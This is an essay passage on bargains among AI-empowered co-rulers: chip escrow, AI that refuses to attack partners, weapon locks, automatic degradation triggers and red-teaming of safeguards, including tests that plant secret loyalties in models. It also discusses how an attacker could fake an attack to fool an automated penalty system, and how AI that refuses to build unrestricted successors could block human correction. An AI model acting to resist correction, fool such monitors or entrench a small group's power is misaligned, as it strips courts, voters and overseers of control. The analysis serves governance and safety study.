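In escrow, a ruler deposits something valuable with a third party and gets it back only if he keeps his promise. Patell and Guest see three difficulties. If the ruler gets the deposit back on a fixed date, he can wait until then and attack. Nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be. And a ruler strong enough to defeat his rivals may be strong enough to take the deposit by force, although he would have to strike two targets at once, which is harder.

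One proposal is to keep AI chips indefinitely in a country that their owner does not control, while letting him use them remotely. If he attacked, the host country could seize or destroy them. Co-rulers would need a willing foreign government, which would gain leverage over them. Three co-rulers could instead host some of each other's chips, with A's in B's territory, B's in C's and C's in A's. But any of them could then begin an attack by seizing the chips he hosts, so hosts should be able to switch the chips off but not use them.

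A stronger kind of measure makes it difficult or impossible for a leader to trample anyone, even if the leader later wants to. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". For example, an AI system might lack dangerous abilities, or have them but refuse to use them in this way. Co-rulers could build systems that reject any order to attack a partner. This would need neither a public nor an outside guarantor, so it suits co-rulers better than most of the other measures.

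This bargain would also need more technical progress than most, because developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that someone else turned into weapons. Each system would also have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same restriction, which could leave people unable to correct a mistake.

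"Active shields" apply the idea to weapons, which could fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest set three conditions: rivals must be able to confirm that the locks are real, most of the arsenal must have them, and nobody must be able to fool the weapons about whether an attack is under way. A simpler lock could stop weapons from working in certain places, because a machine can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a fight.

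They mention a precedent in the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. These locks are an imperfect model for states because they constrain individuals but not the military as a whole. They are a closer model for co-rulers, who need to constrain each other as individuals. Locks based on location would be harder to use, since the rulers may live and work in the same city. Locks on drones also would not prevent a ruler from being arrested at a meeting.

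"Automatic degradation" punishes an attack by disabling something the attacker values. For example, a system that detects a first strike might cut the power to the attacker's military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions returned after a set time unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so the penalty didn't depend on anyone being willing to impose it.

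Co-rulers could use such a default without an outside guarantor if a machine controlled the penalty and none of them controlled the machine. The danger of automatic degradation is a false alarm. An attacker could fake an attack by his rival, and the system would then disarm the rival for him, whereas to fool an active shield he would have to hide his own attack. A short, reversible shutdown would limit the damage from a mistake, though an attacker might need only a few hours.

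### Testing a bargain before relying on it

No rulers whose power depends on AI have tried these bargains, so they would have to test their own. Forethought recommends that AI projects appoint a team to attack their safeguards under realistic conditions, by looking for unauthorised ways into the models and trying to plant secret loyalties. Each co-ruler could send a team to try to defeat the signatures, logs or locks before anyone gave up any strength.

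A ruler whose team finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret. Patell and Guest expect the same problem when rivals negotiate the conditions for an active shield, because each will favour conditions that it secretly knows how to fake. Suppose A finds a flaw that would give him an 80 per cent chance of winning a surprise attack. Attacking would be worth 0.72 to him and peace 0.50, so he would want at least 0.22 to reveal the flaw. B would gain by giving him that much, since B would keep 0.28 instead of the 0.18 he could expect after an attack. But once A has shown him the flaw, B can repair it and refuse to give A anything.

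A third ruler could hold the money. Each ruler would still be unwise to rely on a partner to be honest about the worst flaws, so each would need a team good enough to find them on its own. Each would also need to repeat the tests after every major advance in AI, because passing a test against last year's systems is weak evidence of being able to withstand an attack by this year's.

### Peace among the rulers and power over everyone else

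A bargain that protects the rulers from each other may make it harder for anyone else to remove them. If every ruler has to approve changes to the AI systems' instructions, a single ruler can block a return to elections. AI systems that refuse to act against any of the rulers would also protect them from courts and voters. Patell and Guest warn more generally that technology for locking in a good principle, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty, could also be used to lock in a bad one.

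Divisions between rulers give outsiders some influence. The committee in *AI 2027* gives both parties equal access to its AI partly because a dissatisfied member might talk. In one possible future the scenario describes, members who favour democracy expose their colleagues' plot, and Congress can step in because the AI systems are not all working for one side. If the committee had reached a bargain that satisfied every member, Congress might never have had that chance.

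The public would not necessarily be better off if the rulers fought, because a war between automated armies could kill enormous numbers of people and the winner might rule alone. It would be better to design the bargain so that it also gives others a role. Forethought developed its safeguards to prevent coups, and wants courts, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties to share oversight. Co-rulers could easily copy the signatures and logs but leave those people out.

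Letting outsiders in would help the rulers too. Outsiders who could read the logs would see when a ruler broke a promise, and an assembly that had to renew the chips' licences would help enforce the bargain without being under any single ruler's control. But rulers may refuse. Meng and colleagues describe how an institution with a little power can acquire more than its creators intended, and how rulers who foresee this may never set it up. The best time to ask rulers for these concessions is probably while they all still need the public and each has reason to fear ending up on the losing side.
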